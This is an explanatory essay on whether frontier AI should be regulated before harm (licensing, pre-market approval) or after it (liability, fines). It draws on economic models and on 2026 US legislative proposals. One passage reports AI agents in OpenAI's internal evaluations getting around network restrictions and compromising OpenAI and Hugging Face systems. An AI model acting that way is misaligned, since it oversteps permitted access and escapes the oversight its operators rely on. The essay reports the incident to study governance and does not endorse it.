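# Regulating before or after harm: approval, rules, enforcement and liability when AI capabilities change fast

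## Acting before harm and acting after it

Governments control dangerous products and activities in two broad ways. They can act before harm occurs by checking a product, licensing its maker, or writing rules the firm must follow from the start. Or they can let the firm go ahead and respond to harm with an investigation, a fine or a lawsuit. Lawyers and economists call the first approach *ex ante* and the second *ex post*. Most industries are subject to both. A new drug needs a regulator's approval before anyone can sell it, and people it injures can still sue the company.

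Digital technology has mostly been regulated ex post, meaning after harm occurs. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) describes a worldwide consensus among legislators that online firms should answer for actual breaches of the law, not for failing to foresee harm. Nuclear technology and human cloning were rare exceptions that societies restricted in advance. The consensus was already breaking down by 2023, and frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have strained it further. They raise the question of whether the state should check a model that could do irreversible damage first or punish its developer afterwards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by early December 2026 members of the US Congress had put forward three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models.

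### The tools on one timeline

Suppose a developer trains and releases a model, and an accident later occurs. The tools a state could use come in roughly this order.

| Moment | Tool | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Licence | The firm needs permission to carry on the activity, and can lose it |
| Before release | Pre-market approval | A regulator must accept evidence about this model before anyone may sell or use it |
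| From training onwards | Conduct rule | The firm has a standing duty or prohibition, such as a duty to test for certain dangers |
| From training onwards | Disclosure duty | The firm must publish information or hand it to an authority |
| After a failure | Incident report | The firm must tell an authority what went wrong |
| During an investigation | Interim order | An authority orders a temporary stop before it reaches a final decision |
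| After someone finds a danger | Recall | The firm must withdraw or repair what it has already supplied |
| After a breach | Fine | The firm pays the state |
| After an injury | Lawsuit | The firm pays the victims, if they win |

Actual laws combine several rows of the table. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both became law in late 2025, require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents or face civil penalties. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, judge that the two laws together are beginning to work as a national standard for catastrophic AI risk. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after sale and to report serious incidents. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) describes these duties as central to today's approach to AI harm. American agencies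 for drugs, cars and aircraft have strong powers in their own fields, but *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) notes that no authority covers AI across all of them.

The line between ex ante and ex post is less clear than the table suggests. Curl and Rozenshtein class licensing and testing as prevention, and incident reports and takedown duties as response, but they find elements of both in liability, the legal duty to pay people one has harmed. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, the Harvard economist Steven Shavell (2012) imagines a restaurant with a 4% chance of a fire that would cause $100,000 of harm. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts the chance to 1%. If courts make careless owners pay for fires, an owner without sprinklers faces an expected bill of $4,000 (4% of $100,000), so the owner buys the system. The prospect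 of a lawsuit is enough to get the sprinklers installed before any inspection or fire, provided that the owner has $100,000 to lose and expects the victims to sue.

A rule written in advance depends, in turn, on enforcement after a breach. A fire code that requires sprinklers changes nothing for an owner who expects no inspection and no penalty, and any penalty comes after the breach. The two approaches are better distinguished by what triggers the state to act. In Shavell's account, regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not anyone has come to harm, while courts look into negligence only once harm has occurred. A speeding driver who hits nobody still pays the fine. By the same test, a penalty under SB 53 for failing to publish a safety framework enforces an ex ante rule, even though it follows the breach.

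Ex ante tools also differ in what happens when the regulator is slow to act, and much of the dispute over AI is about this difference. Pre-market approval keeps a product off the market until a regulator agrees to it, so delay or indecision blocks the product. Under a conduct rule, the firm decides for itself that it complies and goes ahead, and if the regulator is slow, nobody stops it.

### Harm that nobody can undo

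Irreversible harm is harm that no later payment, recall or order can undo. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018) similarly calls a loss irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state, or when whatever people can do falls short. Death is the plainest example, and the extinction of a species is another. Curl and Rozenshtein add an election swung by interference, since nobody can "un-vote" it. With AI, some steps are irreversible even before any harm occurs. Once a developer posts a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model) on the internet, anyone can copy them, and a recall order will not bring the copies back.

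The size of a harm is separate from whether it can be reversed. A warehouse fire may destroy a billion dollars' worth of goods, all of which insurers can pay for. A single death after bad medical advice from a chatbot is a far smaller harm, but it is permanent. Human extinction would be both large and irreversible. The two properties also give different reasons for acting early. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defends prevention where a harm is so large that no actor could compensate for it. Payment can't repair an irreversible harm, however rich the firm. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein gives each property its own precautionary principle.

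*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) observes that every loss is literally irreversible, because time runs in one direction. Someone who spends an afternoon on tennis instead of work cannot get it back, and a country that delays an oil project cannot recover the years of supply it forgoes. Irreversibility alone therefore cannot show which losses justify acting early. A regulator who holds back a safe and useful AI model for a year also causes a loss that nobody can restore, and some of the people who would have benefited may die before the model is released.

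Sunstein defends a narrower version of the idea. One useful meaning is option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until people know more. An investor may buy land that holds gold too expensive to mine today, because owning it keeps open the possibility of mining if costs fall. Similarly, a regulator who delays a risky release gives up some months of use to keep the ability to refuse later, with better information. This approach is "act, then learn", where others would "wait and learn". Sunstein's other meaning covers goods that differ in kind from money, such as a species. He thinks this meaning calls for a certain way of thinking about the loss but does not dictate any particular policy.

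Option value is high when useful information will arrive soon and a wrong decision cannot be reversed. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off within the hour, so releasing it that way gives up less option value than posting the weights, at least for harms that emerge slowly.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The difficulty of choosing when to regulate a new technology is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. Early on, control is possible, but too little is known about the technology's harmful consequences to justify it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", he wrote in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. For example, millions of polluting cars were on the road before countries began to clean up the exhaust, and by then manufacturers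 and motorists had an interest in resisting. Chesterman (2023) concludes that the underlying question for emerging technologies is when to regulate, not whether.

The dilemma is a tendency with many exceptions. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* restates it as a tension between knowledge and control, and examines risks that rich democracies have managed well. Air pollution was manageable because new machines still emit familiar substances. Accidents in nuclear power and civil aviation are hard to foresee, but relatively few sites or standard designs carry the risk, competent organisations run them, and engineers can build in layers of protection. The article adds that catching up late is good enough only if the system under strain does not suddenly collapse or change permanently.

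The article's list of hard cases includes "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", which describes a general-purpose model rather well. AI therefore looks like a harder case than exhaust fumes in terms of knowledge, but it resembles reactors in terms of control because only a handful of firms train frontier models. Control becomes harder once model weights circulate freely.

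After setting out his dilemma, Collingridge largely discusses how to avoid it. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument. He advised keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. He also listed the signs that a technology will be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

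Frontier AI shows at least the last two. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that one developer, Anthropic, entered agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running years ahead. Collingridge also thought that competition narrows the options people seriously consider. In September 2026 the leaders of the largest AI laboratories said publicly that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. AI may therefore reach the late stage of the dilemma, in which control is costly, well before anyone understands its effects.

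### Why speed strains both approaches

Legal scholars call the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technology the "pacing problem", and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats it as compounding Collingridge's dilemma. Ex ante rules have to specify what they cover, such as a size of model or a kind of test. If models change in months and legislatures take years, the rules will miss dangerous systems or burden harmless ones. Approval has a similar problem, because the developer may have a successor ready before the reviewer has finished with the current model. Ex post enforcement is also slow. Lawsuits take years, as *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* notes of the pending cases that connect chatbots to psychosis and suicide, and a judgment may concern a product that the firm retired long ago. The International AI Safety Report describes the resulting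 problem as an "evidence dilemma", which the law firm Wiggin summarises as a choice between acting quickly on thin evidence and intervening too late.

How fast a harm happens matters, as well as how fast the technology changes. Curl and Rozenshtein contrast fast harms, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a fake video in the last days of a campaign, with the slow damage of a biased lending system. A remedy that takes two years can still help rejected borrowers somewhat, but it comes too late to do much for voters.

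Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI that exposed problems with both approaches. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in the company's internal training and security evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, so enforcement after the harm would have started at least two months late. Approval before release would not have caught the problem, because the agents were still under evaluation when they did the damage. Of the tools in the table, only a licence or a conduct rule that covers training and testing would have applied in time.

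### Three positions

Some argue that the most dangerous AI systems should need approval before release. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that the possible large-scale harms of frontier AI justify this requirement, and that these harms are too unpredictable for the threat of liability to make developers take the whole risk into account. Few supporters of prior approval want it for every system. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* would require pre-market authorisation only for some systems with significant or severe consequences and leave the great majority, including spell-checkers, to ordinary liability law.

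Others would concentrate on what happens after harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) starts from nearly the same premise as *Certified Safe* but reaches a different conclusion. Its case is that because some AI behaviour emerges only in real use, even sophisticated rules written beforehand cannot reliably anticipate the damage, so the law should focus more on who is responsible afterwards and how victims are compensated. The disagreement is partly about whether regulators predicting harm or courts examining past harm cope better with limited knowledge. The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to favour regulators, since a society can learn from a harm only if it survives well enough to apply the lesson.

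The remaining position combines action before harm with action after it. Curl and Rozenshtein expect that an effective regime will need some of both. A Senate draft from September 2026 would pair a duty of care for AI firms with a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Combining tools can be sensible, but it can also mean just using all of them at once, so defenders of this position still have to say what each tool should do and when.

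The camps disagree on several factual questions. Approval makes sense only if a regulator can tell dangerous models from safe ones before use, without approving too many dangerous ones or refusing or delaying too many safe ones. Those who rely on enforcement after harm need it to arrive while it can still make a difference, and need firms to fear liability that may exceed everything they own. Anyone who writes rules in advance, whether for approval or for conduct, has to show that the rules will still work for the next generation of models. The camps also face a question of fairness, because developers pay first for rules that apply before harm and usually pass the cost on to customers, whereas under liability after harm, victims bear the losses until a court compensates them, if it ever does.

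The choice between regulation and liability arises for accidents in general, not only for AI. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) bases that choice on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone will sue, and what the system costs to run.

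## What economic theory says about the choice

The first of the four considerations in Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation is knowledge, which favours liability in ordinary accidents. The restaurant owner in his sprinkler example knows things an inspector is unlikely to learn, such as the state of the wiring and the habits of the cook. If the person who understands the risk also pays for the harm, the state can leave the choice of precautions to that person.

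A regulator who doesn't know how much harm each firm could do has to set one standard for all of them. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) illustrates the problem with a numerical example in which an accident would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm, and only the firm knows its own figure. The best single standard requires every firm to spend $86.12 on care. That is the right amount for a firm that could do the average harm of $55,000, so safer firms have to spend too much and more dangerous ones can spend too little.

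Firms do not always understand their risks better than regulators do. An agency's doctors may know more about the long-run effects of a chemical than the factory that emits it, and anybody can see the danger of driving explosives through a tunnel. If firms underestimate a risk that the regulator understands, the threat of lawsuits won't make them careful enough, because they respond only to the harm they expect. An AI developer has the model, the test results and the engineers, so it probably knows more than any agency about everyday failures. It is much less clear that anyone knows much about catastrophes that have never happened.

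Liability also depends on victims being able and willing to sue. Shavell points out that a patient with lung cancer may be unable to tell whether it came from the workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes. An illness may appear decades after exposure, or each victim may have lost too little to make suing worthwhile. Similarly, a company that suffers a cyberattack may never find out which AI model, if any, the attackers used.

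Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation. If good precautions prevented every accident, a liability system would cost nothing to run, while a regulator would still have to pay its inspectors. The saving matters most where thousands of small firms each pose a small risk, and less for frontier AI, because inspecting a handful of developers would cost little compared with the harm at stake.

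Shavell thinks actual law follows these considerations, but only roughly, because interest groups also shape it. When somebody's tree falls on a neighbour's garage, the law leaves the matter to a lawsuit. It regulates dams, drugs and toxic waste, and usually imposes liability for the harm they cause as well.

### The firm that cannot pay

Shavell's remaining consideration, whether the injurer can pay, is the most important one for very large harms. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if its assets are too small to pay in full for the harm it could cause.

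Suppose an AI developer with assets of $50 billion could cause an accident costing $500 billion. Spending $200 million a year on precautions would cut the chance of the accident from 0.1% to 0.05% a year. This would reduce society's expected loss by $250 million a year (0.05% of $500 billion), so the precautions are worth the money. But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so they would save it only $25 million a year (0.05% of $50 billion). A firm that cares only about profit will not buy them. The precautions would pay for themselves only if the developer had assets of at least $400 billion.

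The developer in this example understands the risk perfectly, and the court makes no mistakes. The developer would still take some care, buying the same protection at any price below $25 million. In Shavell's notation, the socially best spending on care, *x*, minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident and *h* is the harm. A firm that faces only liability instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *y* is its assets and *q* is the chance that victims sue. If *q* is one half, the developer acts as though a $500 billion accident would cost $25 billion. Once the harm exceeds the firm's assets, a larger harm does not make the firm more careful.

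A rule that requires the precaution avoids the problem if the regulator knows which precaution works and can check that the firm has taken it. Compulsory insurance is another possible remedy. As *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains, premiums would make the firm pay for expected losses in advance, but the law has to require the policy because a judgment-proof firm gains nothing by insuring against damages it would never pay.

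### Why the two tools can work together

Regulation and liability have different weaknesses, which suggests using both. In Shavell's model, every firm must meet a minimum standard and also pay for any harm it does. The standard makes firms take some care even if they don't fear lawsuits. Because liability leads the more dangerous firms to do more than the minimum, the standard can be lower than it would be on its own.

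In the numerical example, if firms have $80,000 each and victims sue 90% of the time, liability alone does better than the $86.12 standard. Combining liability with a lower standard of $70 does better still, and only firms that could do less than about $13,000 of harm have to change what they do because of the standard. If firms have $60,000 and victims sue half the time, no firm expects to pay more than $30,000 for an accident. Liability then never pushes any firm above $86.12, so the best policy is the full standard, with or without lawsuits. A developer with $50 billion that could do $500 billion of harm is probably in this second situation. Liability would still be useful for the many smaller harms that the developer could afford to pay for.

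Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that firms go bankrupt or escape lawsuits. They study negligence, the rule that an injurer pays only if it took less care than the law required. A firm learns what the law required only when a court decides after an accident.

Suppose a firm already spends the ideal amount on safety, so that one more dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. The firm thinks there is an even chance that a court would find its care good enough, so the extra dollar saves it 50 cents in expected damages. The dollar also improves the firm's odds in court, by an amount that depends on how well the firm can predict the court's standard. If it can predict the standard only roughly, another dollar hardly changes the odds, and the firm spends too little. If it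 knows almost exactly what the court will require, a little extra care may free it from liability altogether, so it spends too much.

Kolstad and colleagues cite genetic engineering as a technology for which nobody yet knows what a court would demand. Frontier AI is at least as good an example today. A mandatory minimum corrects underspending on care, since the firm now knows that no court will ask for less. The minimum should be below the ideal level of care, because the fear of lawsuits still pushes the firm above the minimum. If firms were already overspending, however, a minimum would make things worse. The argument assumes that everyone knows the regulator's rule and that the regulator enforces it perfectly. Kolstad and colleagues would use regulation alone if victims had no chance of winning in court, which they suggest may happen when a harm is so new that people can only suspect it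 of being catastrophic.

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects to both models. In the negligence model, a regulator could produce ideal care alone, so there is no reason to keep liability. In Shavell's model, combining the two tools does better only because some injurers escape lawsuits and the courts never correct for it, for instance by doubling damages when only half of victims sue. Schmitz proves that with this correction, and with equally rich firms, one tool alone always does at least as well as both together. Combining them helps if some firms are rich and others poor. The safety standard then controls the poor firms, which have little to lose in court, and liability makes the rich ones take extra care.

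AI developers differ in how much they can pay, from start-ups to companies worth trillions of dollars. But if a harm were too large for even the richest developer to pay for, none of them could cover the damages. Doubling the damages wouldn't help, because a firm that can't pay the original amount can't pay more.

Another argument for setting rules in advance is that courts make errors. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that these errors make lawsuits unpredictable, which scares firms away from useful activities, and that a safety standard set in advance can reduce this fear. Depending on the situation, they would either free a firm that meets the standard from liability or only reduce its penalty. There is some evidence of this fear. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*,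 cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting on implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

The other argument concerns death and serious injury, for which money only partly compensates victims. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that negligence law alone is inefficient for such harms if potential victims can also affect their own exposure to the danger, and that the best policy may combine it with regulation.

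### What waiting is worth

The accident models leave out time, so nobody in them can learn by waiting. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that even someone who doesn't mind risk loses something by giving up option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

In an example with invented numbers, a model would earn society 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it causes a permanent loss of 300. Releasing it now is worth 5, which is earnings of 20 minus an expected loss of 15. A regulator can instead hold the model back for one period and use a perfect test. If the model is safe, which is 95% likely, it earns 10 in the second period, and otherwise it stays off the market. Waiting is therefore worth 9.5, almost twice as much as releasing now, even though it gives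 up the first period's earnings.

Whether waiting is better depends heavily on how accurate the test is. If it catches only half of the dangerous models, a 2.5% chance of the loss remains and waiting is worth only 2.25, so immediate release is better. The two choices are equal if the test catches about 69% of dangerous models. A test that catches all of them but wrongly blocks 47% of safe models also reduces the value of waiting to 5, the same as immediate release. Whether real regulators do better than these thresholds has to be judged from the record on drugs, devices, aircraft and reactors.

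If the harm is 60 instead of 300 and a recall ends it after one period, releasing at once earns 10 in the first period, less an expected harm of 3. In the second period the model earns another 10 if it has turned out safe, for an expected 9.5. The total is 16.5, against 9.5 for waiting, so the regulator should allow the release and monitor the model. But if a dangerous model did more than 200 of harm before the recall, waiting would be better. Large, fast harm can therefore justify delay even when the state can recall the model.

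Regulation also has irreversible costs. Robert Pindyck made this point about environmental policy in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000). A power company that has installed equipment to clean its smoke cannot get the money back if the pollution turns out to be less harmful than feared, which is a reason to delay the rule until more is known. But pollution that stays in the environment is a reason to act sooner, and theory alone does not settle which reason is stronger.

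Suppose that setting up the test in the example costs 4, which nobody can recover. Waiting is then worth 5.5, barely more than immediate release, and at a cost of 5 the advantage is gone. A testing agency would spread this cost over many models. Some other losses would be harder to recover, such as the loss of firms that never start because they can't afford to comply.

### Models made for AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend the argument for waiting to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be a disaster, in which case every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back. A planner who cares only about expected output and damage lowers the estimated chance of a disaster each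 year that passes without one. The planner should adopt the technology gradually, starting in sectors where it could do the least damage.

In their numerical illustration, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The planner's estimate of the chance of disaster would fall to about 8% after 20 years without one and to about 3% after 40. Half of the sectors could not switch back to the old technology, and the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

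Faster growth in a technology's abilities can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. It raises the stakes of a disaster, because the damage grows with those abilities. It also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses only a small share of them. This result holds only if the damage in a sector would exceed what the technology produces there. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The 40 and 60 years therefore depend on the assumed damage, and Acemoglu and Lensman say the true values of their parameters are hugely uncertain.

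Unregulated firms adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it might cause. Taxing its use at a separate rate in each sector would fix this. A single tax for all sectors would slow adoption but could not change the order in which sectors adopt, so the technology might still arrive first where it is most harmful to society. Acemoglu and Lensman show that barring it from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen would at least improve on no regulation. They also doubt that a government could rely on taxing firms after a disaster. By then firms would already have stopped using the technology wherever they could, so the tax would not change their decisions, and they might not believe the threat beforehand.

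In this model, people learn about the new technology's dangers only through the passage of time, so a country that banned it would learn as quickly as one that used it everywhere. The two economists defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology spreads widely. They leave learning through early use to later research.

Gans models this kind of learning over two periods, where the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of uses in which people adopt AI. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 10 per period, that there is a 30% chance that it does damage of 40 per period, and that society can stop using it. Ignoring what people learn, adoption has an expected value of −2 per period, so nobody should adopt AI. But full adoption in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful. Society loses 2 on average in that period, then either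 stops or carries on safely, which is worth 7 on average (70% of 10). The expected total is 5, so society should adopt AI despite the expected loss in the first period.

If adoption is irreversible, a planner who is optimistic about AI should slow down to avoid getting stuck with something harmful. A slightly pessimistic planner, who would otherwise have refused AI altogether, should allow some use in order to learn. If people can learn in a laboratory instead of through real-world use, Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that irreversible adoption is a reason for delay. But he doubts that laboratories can find every kind of harm. Testers can see a tool's direct effects but may miss how people adapt to it, such as how students work once a chatbot can write their essays.

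Gans focuses mainly on lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and says these resemble the harms people feared from the internet. The case for learning through use is fairly strong for such harms, but it is weak for a catastrophe that society might not survive, because Gans's model assumes there is always a second period.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) analyses a middle course, testing before wide release. In its model, an algorithm's harmful effects on society are highly uncertain. Neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing alone produces the best outcome. But if testing is cheap, compulsory testing combined with liability comes close, even if the developer's liability is limited.

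In a new version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) also assume that developers and the regulator disagree about the risk, and that the regulator can't observe what developers believe. Taxes equal to the harm done then fail. In the earlier example, a regulator who puts the chance of a 300 loss at 5% wants the developer to take account of an expected loss of 15, but a developer who puts it at 1% expects to pay only 3. The regulator could raise the tax to correct for this only if it knew how optimistic the developer was. They now recommend that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a limited trial, and after a trial decide whether to release the algorithm to the public or withdraw it. In the model, this achieves the best possible outcome. The policy is close to pre-market approval, except that the regulator can let some products through without a trial.

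All of these models require an estimate of the damage, and it is unclear where that estimate would come from. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem with Acemoglu and Lensman's work in particular. When a new drug may harm the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and what it costs, and only need to find out how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, nobody can even list the possible harms. Carpenter and colleagues propose that some teams write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely and how costly each would be. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism, in an official exercise that specifies the Atlanta street corner where an imaginary radioactive car bomb goes off. Such estimates would still be guesses, but other people could examine and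 criticise them.

The models of adoption also have a planner or regulator decide whether to wait. Developers in a race are in a different position. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players competing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe hurts both players equally, whichever one causes it.

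Suppose the prize is worth 5 and whoever deploys first creates a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs each player 100. Deploying first is worth −5 and coming second is worth −10, so a player who expects the other to deploy will try to get there first, though both would be better off if neither did. If the catastrophe cost 1,000 instead, the gap between first and second would still be 5, because both players bear that cost whoever deploys first. Tan concludes that a larger shared danger does not slow the race, and that smaller disasters along the way would not slow it either. This depends on the second player getting almost nothing and having no protection from the first player's mistakes. If the loser could still do good business, there would be more reason to wait.

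Tan proposes sharing the prize, which reduces the loss from coming second, and making the player that deploys unsafely liable for the catastrophe. To remove the incentive to race completely, the liability would have to equal the combined loss of both players. No company could pay that, and after a severe enough catastrophe there might be no court to order it. Tan replies that a developer cannot know in advance whether a failure would be survivable, so the fear of paying for a survivable one should make it more careful about both. That is reasonable, but a developer with $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion, however large the liability.

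## The case for approval before release

Supporters of approval argue that liability fails for catastrophes, because a developer cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets and no court can undo the harm. They therefore want someone outside the company to examine the evidence before a dangerous model is in use. Approval also shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which has to show in advance that its model is safe enough, whereas under liability a court has to find that something went wrong.

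### From a 2023 paper to bills in Congress

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI models. Two months later Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They gave three reasons for special rules: dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and abilities spread quickly through theft, imitation or open release. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements so that regulators could see what firms were building, and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences. The standards would require developers to assess risks before release, let outsiders examine the model, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

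The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale made a broader case in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They were more concerned with foreseeable harm to vulnerable people, who seldom have any recourse, than with catastrophe. A rejected job applicant, for example, has to discover that software made the decision and then prove that it discriminated. Malgieri and Pasquale would make firms prove beforehand that their systems are secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate for their purpose and correctable. They saw the EU's AI Act as a first attempt at such a regime and wanted it to cover more systems.

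Their scheme would cover many systems whose harms are familiar, while Anderljung and colleagues had in mind a few models whose dangers nobody can fully list. Most American proposals since then have followed Anderljung and colleagues. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley suggested an independent body that would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. To get a licence, developers would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents (Office of Sen. Blumenthal). The senators' later bill would have the Energy Department test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power before it goes on sale, and firms that broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The senators were still pressing for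 a vote in September 2026 (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

By then the federal government was reviewing models informally. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review before release and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing". Less than two weeks later the Commerce Department began using export controls. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these and other steps amount to a de facto licensing regime.

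### The proposals of 2026

| Proposal | When the check happens | Who examines the model | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Before release | Independent verification organisations | Withhold approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Before use inside or outside the company | Government evaluators placed in the company | Block release, or order an emergency halt |
| Amodei's plan | Before a much stronger model helps to build the next one | Outside auditors and evaluators placed in the company | Block training or release |
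| ControlAI's plan | Before training | A national AI regulator | Refuse a licence |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a package that Targeted News Service carried. He had explained his thinking in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), arguing that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and that this had failed. His bill comes closest to the approval that a new drug needs. Developers could not release an advanced model without a licence from a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and outside organisations would do the checking. Hashim and colleagues see the bill as putting the administration's current practice into law. They mention neither a deadline for the regulator's decision nor the standard that a model must meet, which are the first things a developer would want to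 know.

The SAFE AI Act would go further in regulating how companies develop AI. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced it in November, and a discussion draft followed. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require a set amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues judge that these powers would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could order a halt almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

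In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside the company with access much like an employee's), speed limits on AI that improves AI, and control over the general pace of progress. According to an Axios report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), the speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days. It applies to what a model does inside the company, so on its own it would not delay sales to customers.

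That difference matters for accidents that happen before release, such as the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The SAFE AI Act's check before internal use might have covered the break-in, depending on whether a security test counts as use.

Amodei opposes a general pause, calling it infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes that careful developers can make it safe. The campaign group ControlAI disagrees. Its plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), would prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and require a license to train other large models or run a large computing cluster. Refusing a training license under this plan would prevent the model from being built, whereas a refusal under the MONITOR Act would leave a finished model on the developer's servers, where someone could still steal or misuse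 it.

### How the argument runs

The case for approval has four steps, and each can fail separately.

Some harms from AI may be impossible to compensate. Opponents of approval rarely dispute this in principle, but they dispute how likely such harms are. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said of the fears about AI that "this is becoming a panic", in an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. If he is right about how likely these harms are, the case for approval is much weaker, even if the rest of it is sound.

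Developers do not bear the full loss, partly because of the judgment-proof problem and partly because of competition. A company that waits alone loses sales and researchers to rivals that do not. Anthropic, for example, adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days before a new frontier model may help to improve the next, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. That is between a sixth and a quarter of the wait that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to impose on everyone. Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. So a company can slow down somewhat without a law, but Anthropic appears to have stopped well short of what Amodei thinks is needed.

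Sacks draws the opposite lesson. According to Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*, he told Amodei in September to go ahead and slow down, since Anthropic was itself the frontier and needed nobody's permission. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also said that safety was the companies' responsibility. This argument works against a developer that claims to be helpless, but less well against the worry about competitors, because a leader that stops for three months cannot make the second-placed company stop too.

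Few firms need supervising. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican, defended the FRONTIER Act, a milder bill that relies on audits and reports, because it covers only the "handful of companies" at the frontier of AI (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A drawback of having so few is that each company is much larger than the agency that supervises it, and both will want to hire the same few experts.

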